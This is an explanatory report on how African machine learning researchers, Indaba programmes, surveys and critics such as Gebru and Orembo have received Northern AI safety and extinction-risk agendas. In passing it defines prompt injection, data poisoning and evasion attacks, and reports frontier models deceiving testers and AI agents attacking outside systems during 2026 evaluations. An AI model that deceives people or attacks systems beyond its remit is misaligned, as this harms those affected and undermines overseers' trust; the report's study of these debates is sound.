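# How African machine learning researchers have received Northern AI safety and existential-risk agendas

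## The researchers and the agenda they were asked to respond to

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. Its leading institutions are in North America and Europe: the companies that build the largest models, the public bodies that test them, and the foundations that fund research into their dangers. Many people in the field fear damage on the scale of a pandemic, and some think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Since 2023 they have raised these fears with governments and scientists around the world, including scientists in African countries, where no company trains models as large as those built in North America and Europe.

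Africa has a growing community in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its members had their own research priorities well before the safety debate reached them. Some regard the Northern concern with extinction as a distraction, some have joined the technical work on AI safety, and many have published no opinion on it.

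### The Deep Learning Indaba

The community's main meeting is the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual week of lectures, tutorials and research presentations organised by volunteers. In Zulu, an indaba is a gathering where people share news and discuss their common affairs. The organisers write on the event's *About Us* page that they want Africans to be "active shapers and owners" of advances in AI as well as observers.

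The first Indaba took place in 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, with almost 300 participants from 22 African countries, according to Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* (2018). It has since moved around the continent, including to Senegal in 2024, Rwanda in 2025 and Nigeria in 2026. Vukosi Marivate, a professor of computer science at the University of Pretoria, co-founded the Indaba. In *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026), Marivate likens its movement to the travelling court of the Mutapa Empire, which carried news and advice between communities in what are now Zimbabwe and Mozambique.

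The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2025) states that 988 people attended that year's meeting in person and more than 200 took part online. Nearly 3,000 had applied. The organisers gave out 390 travel grants, enough for about two in five in-person attendees. They describe students as the majority of attendees, but their counts (122 undergraduates, 138 master's students and 98 doctoral researchers) add up to only 358. Either way, many attendees are at the start of their careers, and their views may differ from those that senior figures publish.

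Most members meet at an IndabaX, a smaller Indaba that local volunteers organise in their own country. The programme began with 13 events in 2018, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Empowering Africa's AI Future* (2026) page. In 2025 it extended to 47 countries, though three of the planned events did not take place for lack of money or organisation. About 6,000 people attended the other 44. The average grant per event was $2,000.

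Most of these researchers' work is applied, and much of it concerns language. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and in a paper in the Indaba's 2025 proceedings, Hussen and colleagues found that current language models support 42 of them. The volume's 19 papers also cover crops, wildlife, public health, robotics, bias in medical and educational software, and models small enough to run on cheap hardware. Cynthia Amol of Maseno University in Kenya won the prize for the best master's thesis, for which she built a detector for political misinformation in the mixture of Swahili and English that Kenyans use online. The Deep Learning Indaba (2025) workshops covered a similar range of topics, including finance, climate and quantum machine learning. Several specialist networks grew out of earlier workshops, including Masakhane, which develops language technology for African languages, and SisonkeBiotik,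 which works on health.

### Three groups of speakers

Discussions of "African perspectives" on AI safety often run together people with different jobs, in different places, who know different things.

Machine learning researchers on the continent, such as Marivate and Jordan Masakuna, who works on anomaly detection, robotics and medical AI at the University of Kinshasa, build and test models at African universities and companies. This report is most concerned with how they have received the safety agenda, but they are also the hardest to quote on it because they publish mostly about datasets, models and applications. Workshop programmes and lists of accepted papers are better evidence of what they chose to work on than of what they believe about the long-term dangers of AI, since a person can think a danger is real and still spend a career on speech recognition for Wolof.

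African researchers in the diaspora do similar work from North America or Europe, sometimes inside the companies that helped write the safety agenda. They have always been part of the Indaba, whose steering group is made up of Africans on the continent and abroad. The Indaba also has close ties to Northern industry. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026) lists company staff on the Indaba's sponsorship, communications and project-competition teams. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, is probably the most widely quoted diaspora researcher. Her criticism of Northern AI companies gets much of its force from her first-hand experience of them, but her opinions can't be taken to represent those of researchers in Kigali or Lagos.

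African governance scholars study law, institutions and public policy, and they have written much of the African literature that uses the term "AI safety". *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper whose 25 authors describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa. Seven work at the Global Center on AI Governance, and several others work at policy and social-science bodies such as Research ICT Africa and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. Others are academics at the University of Cape Town and at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, and four are at European universities. The boundaries of this group are loose, and Marivate also crosses them as a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and of the African AI Council. However, the paper presents its authors' recommendations and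 is not based on a survey of the Indaba's members.

### The Northern safety agenda

The term "Northern safety agenda" covers the priorities and distinct vocabulary that AI laboratories, safety institutes and funders in North America and Europe share on the dangers of advanced AI.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and plan a journey, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. As AI improves, a model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next.

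An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny from which no recovery is possible. A person can therefore worry about existential risk from AI without expecting everyone to die.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value, and misalignment is the failure to do so. If developers want a truthful assistant but train it by rewarding answers that users like, it may learn to flatter users instead. This can happen without malice or a technical fault in the usual sense. Flattery from a chatbot is a nuisance, but people in the field worry about the same kind of error in a system that can act on its own and that its developers cannot easily correct.

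A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model can cause, or tends to cause, a specified harm. Testers might ask a model for help with making a pathogen and have biologists judge how much the answers would help a novice. In red-teaming, people work without a fixed set of questions and try to find a system's failures before others encounter them.

These ideas had circulated among specialists for years. Three events in 2023 gave them a much larger public.

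The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number later passed 31,000.

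The pause letter's signatories asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, as well as about machines that might replace humanity and a loss of control over civilisation. The letter's first supporting reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Gebru wrote with Emily Bender and two others about the harms of ever-larger language models. The organisers thus drew on work from a tradition whose concerns differed from theirs.

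Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, reduced the message to a single sentence. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, gives the text, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short so that people could sign it without having to agree on anything else. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is the clearest case of what critics call extinction-risk framing, the presentation of AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the press release that society also had to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation,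 but the statement itself did not mention them.

None of the first fifty signatories on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page worked at an African institution. One of them, James Manyika of Google, comes from Zimbabwe, which is one reason to treat the diaspora separately. Many more people signed the statement, so this count shows whom the organisers chose to list first but not how many African researchers agreed. The list does have a link to African machine learning through Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is third on it and which donates to the Indaba. But the Indaba has 38 sponsors and partners, and its largest donor provides less than 15% of its budget, so this link is weak evidence that any one company sets its programme.

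The agenda reached governments on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them. The governments were most concerned about deliberate misuse and about models that escape their developers' control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was milder than the May statement because it did not use the word "extinction", and it committed the three African governments to little beyond cooperation on research and on policy suited to their own circumstances.

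Governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models, after the Bletchley summit. Segun and colleagues list institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. Africa had none when they wrote, and they propose one. They also note that some institutes have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

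The change of name may matter more than it seems. Segun and colleagues use "safety" to mean preventing any unintended harm from AI, from technical failures to large social and economic effects. They use "security" more narrowly, to mean protecting models, data and infrastructure against attack and using AI in cyber-defence. By those definitions, if a chatbot gives a mother dangerous medical advice in Hausa because its developers had little Hausa text to train it on, that is a safety problem but not a security one. If the institutes narrow their work to match their new names, they will have less room to address the kinds of failure that Indaba members study.

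### Safety and ethics

Fairness, transparency and accountability belong to a different Northern programme, usually called AI ethics. A researcher in that tradition might ask whether a bank's lending software rejects women more often than men with the same income, whether a rejected applicant can find out why, and who is responsible for mistakes. These questions arise even when the system isn't powerful. Safety researchers in the Northern sense ask what the most powerful systems could do, or help someone do, and much of what they fear has not happened yet.

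The two programmes overlap, for instance on disinformation, but the governments at Bletchley treated them separately. They affirmed that fairness, transparency, bias and privacy all needed attention, but they drew up a joint agenda and promised an international research network for the "particular safety risks" of frontier models. The UK government text leaves the ethical questions largely to efforts already under way elsewhere.

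African researchers who dislike the safety agenda often side with the ethicists, but they have questioned Northern ethics as well. The TrustAI workshop at the 2025 Indaba argued that trustworthy systems for Africa have to reflect the continent's own values and history. Another workshop, Centring Data in African AI, questioned the standard remedy in the fairness literature for models that work badly for Africans, which is to collect more African data. Its abstract in the Deep Learning Indaba programme describes a tension between inclusion and appropriation, because people may gain a model that recognises their speech but lose control of the recordings used to build it. The workshop aimed to discuss who gets paid, who holds the licence, and whose labour goes into the data. A third workshop, Responsible AI: from Africa to the World, complained that global scientific venues do not warmly welcome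 research from the continent. These are short abstracts written to attract participants, and they stop well short of rejecting AI ethics. But they suggest that part of the disagreement is about who sets the questions, and that it would remain if Northern institutions simply replaced one list of concerns with another.

African responses to the safety agenda fall into four broad positions, and a researcher may hold more than one. Some researchers want to prioritise present harms from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and failure in African languages. Others prioritise AI sovereignty, the ability of African countries and communities to build, run and govern their own data, models and infrastructure. The organisers of the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) took this as their theme. A third position, most common among governance scholars, is to keep the word "safety" but redefine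 it around African conditions, to include issues such as election interference and dependence on foreign technology. Other African researchers have joined technical safety research and work on evaluating and aligning advanced models.

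## How much room AI safety gets at the Indaba, and what surveys can tell

The Indaba publishes a programme for each annual meeting, so anyone can check how often AI safety comes up. One simple way is to count the sessions whose title or abstract names AI safety, alignment or catastrophic risk. This would exclude a workshop on biased medical software, although Segun and colleagues define safety broadly enough to call such software a safety problem. But a narrow rule shows more clearly than a broad one how far the Northern safety agenda in particular has reached the programme.

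### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

None of the published abstracts for the 12 workshops accepted at the 2025 Deep Learning Indaba mentions AI safety, alignment as a research problem, or catastrophic risk. The closest is the abstract for the TrustAI workshop, whose organisers wanted systems "aligned with ethical principles", and a more generous count would include it. The Compute Workshop's organisers listed "safe computing" among their topics, but they meant cybersecurity. The workshop called Responsible AI was mostly about how African research fares abroad.

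The Deep Learning Indaba (2025) announced on Bluesky that its first keynote speaker would be Verena Rieser, a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, with a talk on AI alignment on the morning of 18 August. After the talk, the organisers wrote that she had challenged the idea of a single "gold standard" for alignment and called for an approach that goes beyond narrow safety metrics and allows for human values that differ and sometimes conflict. Their summary is only a few lines long, so it is better evidence of what they took from the talk than of what Rieser argued. More people may have heard about alignment from her than would have at a workshop, since six workshops divided the audience on each of the two workshop days.

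The Deep Learning Indaba (2026) received 67 proposals for workshops and sessions and accepted 22. Two titles appear twice in the published list, which leaves 20 distinct ones. One of them meets the rule, "Building Red-Teaming Capacity for AI Safety Evaluation in African Contexts", which its proposers subtitled a hands-on protocol workshop. The word "capacity" suggests that they thought too few people on the continent could do such work. The organisers' announcement gives titles without abstracts, so it is unclear which failures the participants looked for. They could have tested whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether it would produce ethnic insults in a language its developers had never checked.

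The Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted Tutorials & Skill Sessions* (2026) adds eight tutorials and four shorter skills sessions, all with abstracts. One tutorial, an introduction to model alignment, meets the rule. A skills session led by Manar Hamed comes close, but it isn't counted because Hamed called the subject AI security. It covered evasion attacks (altering an input to fool a model), the poisoning of training data, and prompt injection (using hidden text to override the operator's instructions to a language model).

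| Programme | Sessions | Published text | Sessions that meet the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 workshops | 12 | Titles and abstracts | 0 |
| 2026 workshops | 20 | Titles only | 1 |
| 2026 tutorials | 8 | Titles and abstracts | 1 |
| 2026 skills sessions | 4 | Titles and abstracts | 0 |

The increase from no workshops in 2025 to two sessions out of 32 in 2026 is too small to call a trend. The 2026 figure may also be too low, because a workshop with a neutral title could have discussed safety in its abstract. Both figures exclude the national IndabaX events, at least one of which included a safety workshop in 2023.

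A looser reading of the 2026 list shows more overlap with the Northern agenda. At least four of the 20 workshops were about whether tests of AI systems can be trusted: the red-teaming workshop, one on evaluations in health and education, one on lessons from real evaluations, and that year's TrustAI workshop. The Northern safety institutes also spend much of their time designing tests and debating what the results mean, although they usually focus on other harms. Evaluation is probably the part of the Northern agenda closest to what Indaba members already do.

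The prizes show less overlap. The Deep Learning Indaba honoured seven people in 2026 for work that included breast cancer screening, drone inspection and language tools for Chad, and none of the seven citations is about the dangers of advanced AI. The closest is for Hellina Hailu Nigatu, an Ethiopian researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, who studied gender bias in machine translation for Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. A keyword search for "alignment" would also have counted the citation for Everlyn Chimoto's doctoral thesis, but the term there is "sentence alignment", which means matching sentences in one language with their translations in another.

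### The TrustAI workshops

TrustAI is the closest thing the Indaba has to its own tradition of safety work. Its 2026 workshop was the fourth, so at one a year it must have begun by 2023. In 2025 the organisers held a full-day workshop on public awareness and engagement, and invited practitioners and other interested groups as well as researchers. In 2026 they turned to the more technical question of how far to trust "LLM-as-judges", and what the answer means for Africa.

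An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, but a judge is unreliable in a language it understands poorly. Yorùbá makes up 0.008% of the data in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on, according to the Indaba's citation for the winner of its 2026 master's prize, Akinbobola Adegboyega. A judge trained on so little Yorùbá may pass a harmful answer or fail a good one. If a laboratory uses the same judge in its safety evaluations, its results for Yorùbá will contain the same errors, perhaps without anyone noticing. So researchers at a workshop that never mentions catastrophe could still find faults in the methods that Northern evaluators depend on.

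The organisers use "trustworthy" more broadly than this. In their 2025 abstract they give most weight to AI's effects on society. They want systems to suit African cultures, work for problems in healthcare, agriculture and finance, and benefit marginalised communities. None of this depends on how powerful the system is, so even a simple program that diagnoses cassava disease can be untrustworthy in their sense if it fails on the phones farmers own.

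Whether TrustAI counts as an AI safety workshop depends on the definition. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, defined safety for its respondents as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operator's intentions. By that definition TrustAI is a safety workshop, and the 2025 count is at least one. In the survey, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give safety more priority. People who quote the 68% as support for work on catastrophic risk are quoting answers to a much broader question.

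### Selection and sponsors

The Indaba's programme includes only sessions that someone proposed and reviewers preferred to others. In 2026 the Indaba turned down at least 45 proposals and did not publish their titles. If several of those were about AI safety, the community is more interested in the subject than the programme suggests. If the red-teaming workshop was the only safety proposal, then every safety proposal was accepted. The organisers' choice of AI sovereignty as the theme must also have affected what people proposed, since a proposal that fits the theme has a better chance.

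Sponsors' money may also influence the programme. Google Research (2026) lists Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet as trustees of the Indaba, and other colleagues as chair of its awards and members of its operations committee. If anything, the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that this sponsor has brought awkward questions about powerful AI to the Indaba rather than kept them off the programme. The 2025 alignment keynote came from Google DeepMind. In 2026 the company also scheduled two question-and-answer sessions at its booth on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for society. AGI is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The presenter, Alex Goldin, planned to discuss work from Google DeepMind's Post-AGI Research Team and ask attendees which research should come first in preparing for AGI.

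These sessions were separate from the community-proposed workshops, so they do not show that Indaba members wanted to discuss AGI. But Google's commercial interests are a poor guide to what its staff contribute. Google Research also lists Prince Mireku as organiser and Rosanne Liu as adviser of a workshop on building AI agents in Africa "without frontier-model dependency", meaning with less reliance on the kind of model Google sells.

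### ICLR 2023 in Kigali

The Indaba's small count would mean more if other machine learning conferences had held many sessions on existential risk, but one account suggests that in 2023 they did not. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading meetings, took place in Kigali early that May, between the pause letter and the extinction statement. The day after the statement appeared, Sara Hooker, then head of the research non-profit Cohere for AI and previously at Google Brain, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at the conference. She said the few researchers who raised it told her they felt marginalised.

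Hooker's account is weak evidence about African researchers, because she was a researcher from Northern industry describing an international conference held in Africa, and only some of those present were African researchers. It is also one person's impression, and she had a stake in the argument because she thought long-term risks were getting too much attention compared with the risks of models already in use. However, her remark about colleagues who felt marginalised came from people on the other side of that argument. If Hooker was right about ICLR, the absence of existential risk from the Indaba's workshops would be normal for a machine learning conference and would need no explanation specific to Africa. Counting ICLR's own sessions under the same rule would test this better than relying on her memory.

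### What researchers say they worry about

Surveys are more direct evidence of opinion, because researchers give their own views. But the two best-known surveys seem at first to contradict each other.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers on the online research archive arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team invited 99,516 of them at random and obtained 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

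The team regards the 3% figure as a "corrective" to the safety field's attention to speculative, long-term risks. The figure does count against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is less useful for showing how seriously they take the possibility, because the question allowed only one worry. A person who thinks extinction quite likely, but expects deepfakes to disrupt next year's election, might well have answered "misinformation".

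The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how finely one divides the answers. The researchers sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer, and separated existential risk from alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Together the four come to 11% at most, about the same as malicious use. Worries about how people use AI also grow when combined, to nearly 25%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% does not tell the full story and that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

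Few respondents named present harms such as discrimination either. Only 4.5% named bias, barely more than named alignment and control, and 3.8% named inequality. Women mentioned bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%), which suggests that a researcher's own social position affects the answer. Most respondents in this worldwide sample did share a common African complaint, that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

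The other large effort is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, asks for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues. Different groups answered slightly different questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

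Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster has reason to want more safety research, and may still worry more about something that is already happening. When asked about concern, the AI Impacts respondents gave answers similar to those of the London respondents. Asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next thirty years, 86% put the spread of false information in the top two categories, more than for any other item.

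Each team also has its own preferences. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats its respondents as if they could predict the future. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, partly funded the AI Impacts survey. The London team studies the social side of science and wants the public to have more say in it. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. To show how easily such estimates change, they cite an earlier study in which members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events.

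Simple agreement questions can be just as hard to interpret. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The same table could be used to argue that experts were alarmed or that they were not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that answers are sensitive to wording and that such samples may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field.

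### The missing African respondents

Neither set of surveys supports a claim about African researchers. The London team's respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Only 714 worked in low- and middle-income countries, the group to which nearly all African countries belong, and 60% of those were in China or India. That leaves about 285 people across 45 other countries, including those in Latin America and the rest of Asia. Even if all 285 had been African, 3.4% of them would be about ten people. The survey was available only in English, which probably hindered recruitment in French- and Portuguese-speaking cities such as Dakar and Maputo.

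The AI Impacts figures are even harder to use. Grace and colleagues compared regions on one question, when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree. There were 624 from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from "Other Regions". Africans are counted in the last group, along with South Americans and Australians. A Ghanaian who studied in Kumasi and now works in California would be in that group, but a Kenyan who studied in London and returned to Nairobi would count as European. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summarises a further survey from 2024, gives no breakdown by region.

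This gap is likely because AI Impacts recruits respondents from people who have published at the most competitive venues. At the 2026 Indaba, Steven Kolawole led a skills session for people trying to publish at those venues. He wrote in its abstract that doing so without a laboratory, an adviser or a cluster of specialised processors "feels nearly impossible". The Indaba draws many students, most of whom would never have received a survey invitation.

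The world average may not represent African researchers, because opinion in this field varies with where people come from. In the AI Impacts results, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected those all-capable machines 11 years earlier than everyone else did. No known survey covers African machine learning researchers' views on AI safety, although a small or unpublished one may exist. A short questionnaire at an Indaba registration desk, in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, would provide more evidence of those views than all the surveys above.

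The AI Impacts data suggest that a lack of safety sessions at the Indaba need not mean a lack of concern. Some respondents read a summary of the alignment problem as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Researchers in Lagos or Kampala could also take alignment seriously and leave it to others, just as researchers at the world's best-equipped institutions can.

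Limited computing power also leaves African researchers with fewer problems to choose from. The leaders of one 2026 Indaba tutorial promised each participant a $5 credit for time on an African-hosted graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models. They wrote that session time-outs and limited computing power on free services keep African projects from moving past the experimental stage. Some researchers may stay away from the safety of frontier models simply because they can't afford to study them.

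## The case that present harms should come first

Cost may keep some researchers away from frontier AI, but others object to the Northern safety agenda itself, because they think it puts the wrong dangers first. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems already harm people in Africa.
2. Researchers have documented these harms, and companies and governments could remedy them.
3. Extinction scenarios are conjecture.
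4. Many of the people who warn of extinction also build advanced AI and profit from it.

Critics of the Northern AI safety agenda conclude that it serves the people who wrote it and that present harms should come first. No single author makes the whole argument about Africa. Researchers in the diaspora, above all Timnit Gebru, developed most of it during disputes with American technology companies, and policy researchers on the continent have supplied many of the African examples.

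### The reply to the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, published her best-known statement of the argument, a reply to the pause letter (DAIR, 2023). She wrote it with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on the language-model paper that the letter's organisers had cited. Gebru is the only one of the four born in Africa.

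They wrote that the harms from "so-called AI" are "real and present", and listed three. Companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media reproduces old forms of oppression and pollutes public information. A small number of people are gaining power, which makes inequality worse. The four complained that the letter addressed none of this. That was a little unfair, since the letter's signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, although they asked only what machines might do.

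The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They disagreed with the letter mainly about responsibility, writing that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

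Gebru has raised the question of responsibility several times. At an event hosted by Data & Society, a research institute in New York, she said that people now ask what a superintelligent "thing" will do, when they should ask about the people who are amassing power and stealing data. She told The Markup, an investigative news site, that humanlike descriptions of language models let companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a patient. If reporters write that the chatbot deceived her, readers will wonder about its intentions rather than about the company that released a medical product without testing it. This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't count against the technical worry, because a system can do damage its developers never intended, however people describe it.

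### Harms in Africa and their remedies

Some of the clearest African evidence concerns the kind of labour described in the DAIR reply, although the reply does not mention Africa. A Time profile of Gebru describes DAIR's research on the technology industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them from the Global South. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan advocate for such workers, told the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, that laws are not holding the companies accountable. She said Meta had claimed, in a case that was still going on, that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it is not registered there. Kinyua prefers to name companies in public, which she says has worked because they dislike bad publicity.

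Her account supports the premise that the harms are real but complicates the premise that they can be remedied. Better pay, psychological care, and a court with power over the employer would help, but workers struggle to get these things when the company keeps its distance from them and operates from another country. Still, people know what a remedy would look like, which they do not for a superintelligent system that has escaped control.

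Others on the continent have asked who is harmed. In the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), a participant in a discussion with Samuel Segun, lead author of the African white paper on safety, writes that the risks are neither hypothetical nor evenly distributed. The participant asks whose water will cool a data centre and whose job will disappear when a call centre installs chatbots. These are good questions, but answering them would require measurement.

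Liz Orembo states the complaint most precisely. She is a policy researcher at Research ICT Africa, not a machine learning researcher, and serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, help make a biological weapon or act on its own. Deployment risks come from how a system interacts with the institution that uses it and the society around it, and include discrimination, surveillance, language failures and automated decisions that nobody can challenge.

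Orembo argues that a model can become dangerous without changing if the relationships around it change, and one of her examples is medical translation. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" and confused categories of disease. A translation model could work well in English and French and pass every test for dangerous knowledge about pathogens. If a clinic then uses it in a language its developers never tested, and no one there checks the result, a patient may get instructions that could kill her.

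She also explains why a safeguard that works in one country may fail in another. A company's transparency report is useful where journalists will read it and regulators or courts can act on it. Where those institutions are weak, the company may disclose a fault and face no consequences.

Orembo's distinction is useful, but her two categories overlap. The mistranslation is also a fault in the model, which testers could find before release if they included the language, and a model's knowledge of pathogens harms nobody until someone uses it. Much of the difference therefore lies in what testers choose to look for. The categories also don't match the division between present and speculative dangers. Orembo reports that scientists at a UN meeting in July 2026 warned that frontier models had already shown an ability to deceive humans. She accepts the premises about present harms, but she also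 calls such concerns "legitimate" and says they deserve serious attention.

Her evidence is also uneven. She cites a scientific panel for the translation errors, but she doesn't name the systems behind the other harms or estimate how many people they affect. Those harms include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and a welfare system that allows no appeal.

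The critics also do technical work on Africa. DAIR's *Research philosophy* lists a project in which Raesetje Sefala, Dylan Baker, Nyalleng Moorosi and Gebru used satellite images and computer vision to study the effects of South African apartheid. This is weak evidence that AI harms Africans, because the project used AI to help measure harm done by apartheid. It is better evidence of what the critics would like machine learning to do.

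### Extinction as conjecture

A fuller case against extinction scenarios comes from outside Africa. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. It argues that the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and technology develop, and that physical limits would hinder such a system. It also predicts that researchers will have several chances to reduce the danger by working on tangible problems, without making existential risk a global priority. The article notes that rigorous published studies already examine present harms.

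The difference in evidence would exist whether the chance of extinction were one in ten or one in a billion, since nobody can study an extinction afterwards. It is a reason to distrust any estimate, because the median of 5% or 10% from researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is a guess, as is a confident claim that the figure is close to zero.

Some of the steps towards a catastrophe have also become less speculative. Researchers now find deception in tests of frontier models, and in 2026 AI agents attacked outside organisations' systems during evaluations. These events fall far short of extinction, and a critic can reasonably say that the remaining steps are still speculation.

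### Money and the TESCREAL argument

Some of the people who warn of extinction also build the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the more than 350 people who signed the extinction statement (Goudarzi, 2023). The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, received about $4.2 million in 2021 from the Musk Foundation, its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

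The DAIR critics say a company can gain by calling its own technology deadly, because such talk exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from the company's present conduct. Executives can also sound responsible about the distant future while resisting rules that would cost them money now. A writer in Undark, a science magazine, finds it telling that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulations there became too burdensome.

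Self-interest explains some signatories better than others. Geoffrey Hinton signed the extinction statement as an emeritus professor, and the pause proposed in the earlier letter would have delayed the leading laboratories. But in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Gebru says that Elon Musk warns of apocalypse whenever he cannot control a leading AI company, and then announces one of his own.

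Her deeper explanation is ideological. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they think drive the race to build AGI:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence.
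- Cosmists, in the modern form, want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning.
- Effective altruists try to do the most good they can.
- Longtermists hold that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future.

Longtermism matters most for the dispute over priorities. Torres illustrates it with an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the accessible universe in the future. About 1.3 billion people today live in multidimensional poverty, a measure that counts poor health and schooling as well as living standards. If all possible lives count equally, and an action's value is the number of lives it saves multiplied by its chance of success, then cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would be worth 10³⁴ lives, vastly more than ending poverty for everyone alive. A person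 who accepts this reasoning would put extinction ahead of every present harm in Africa.

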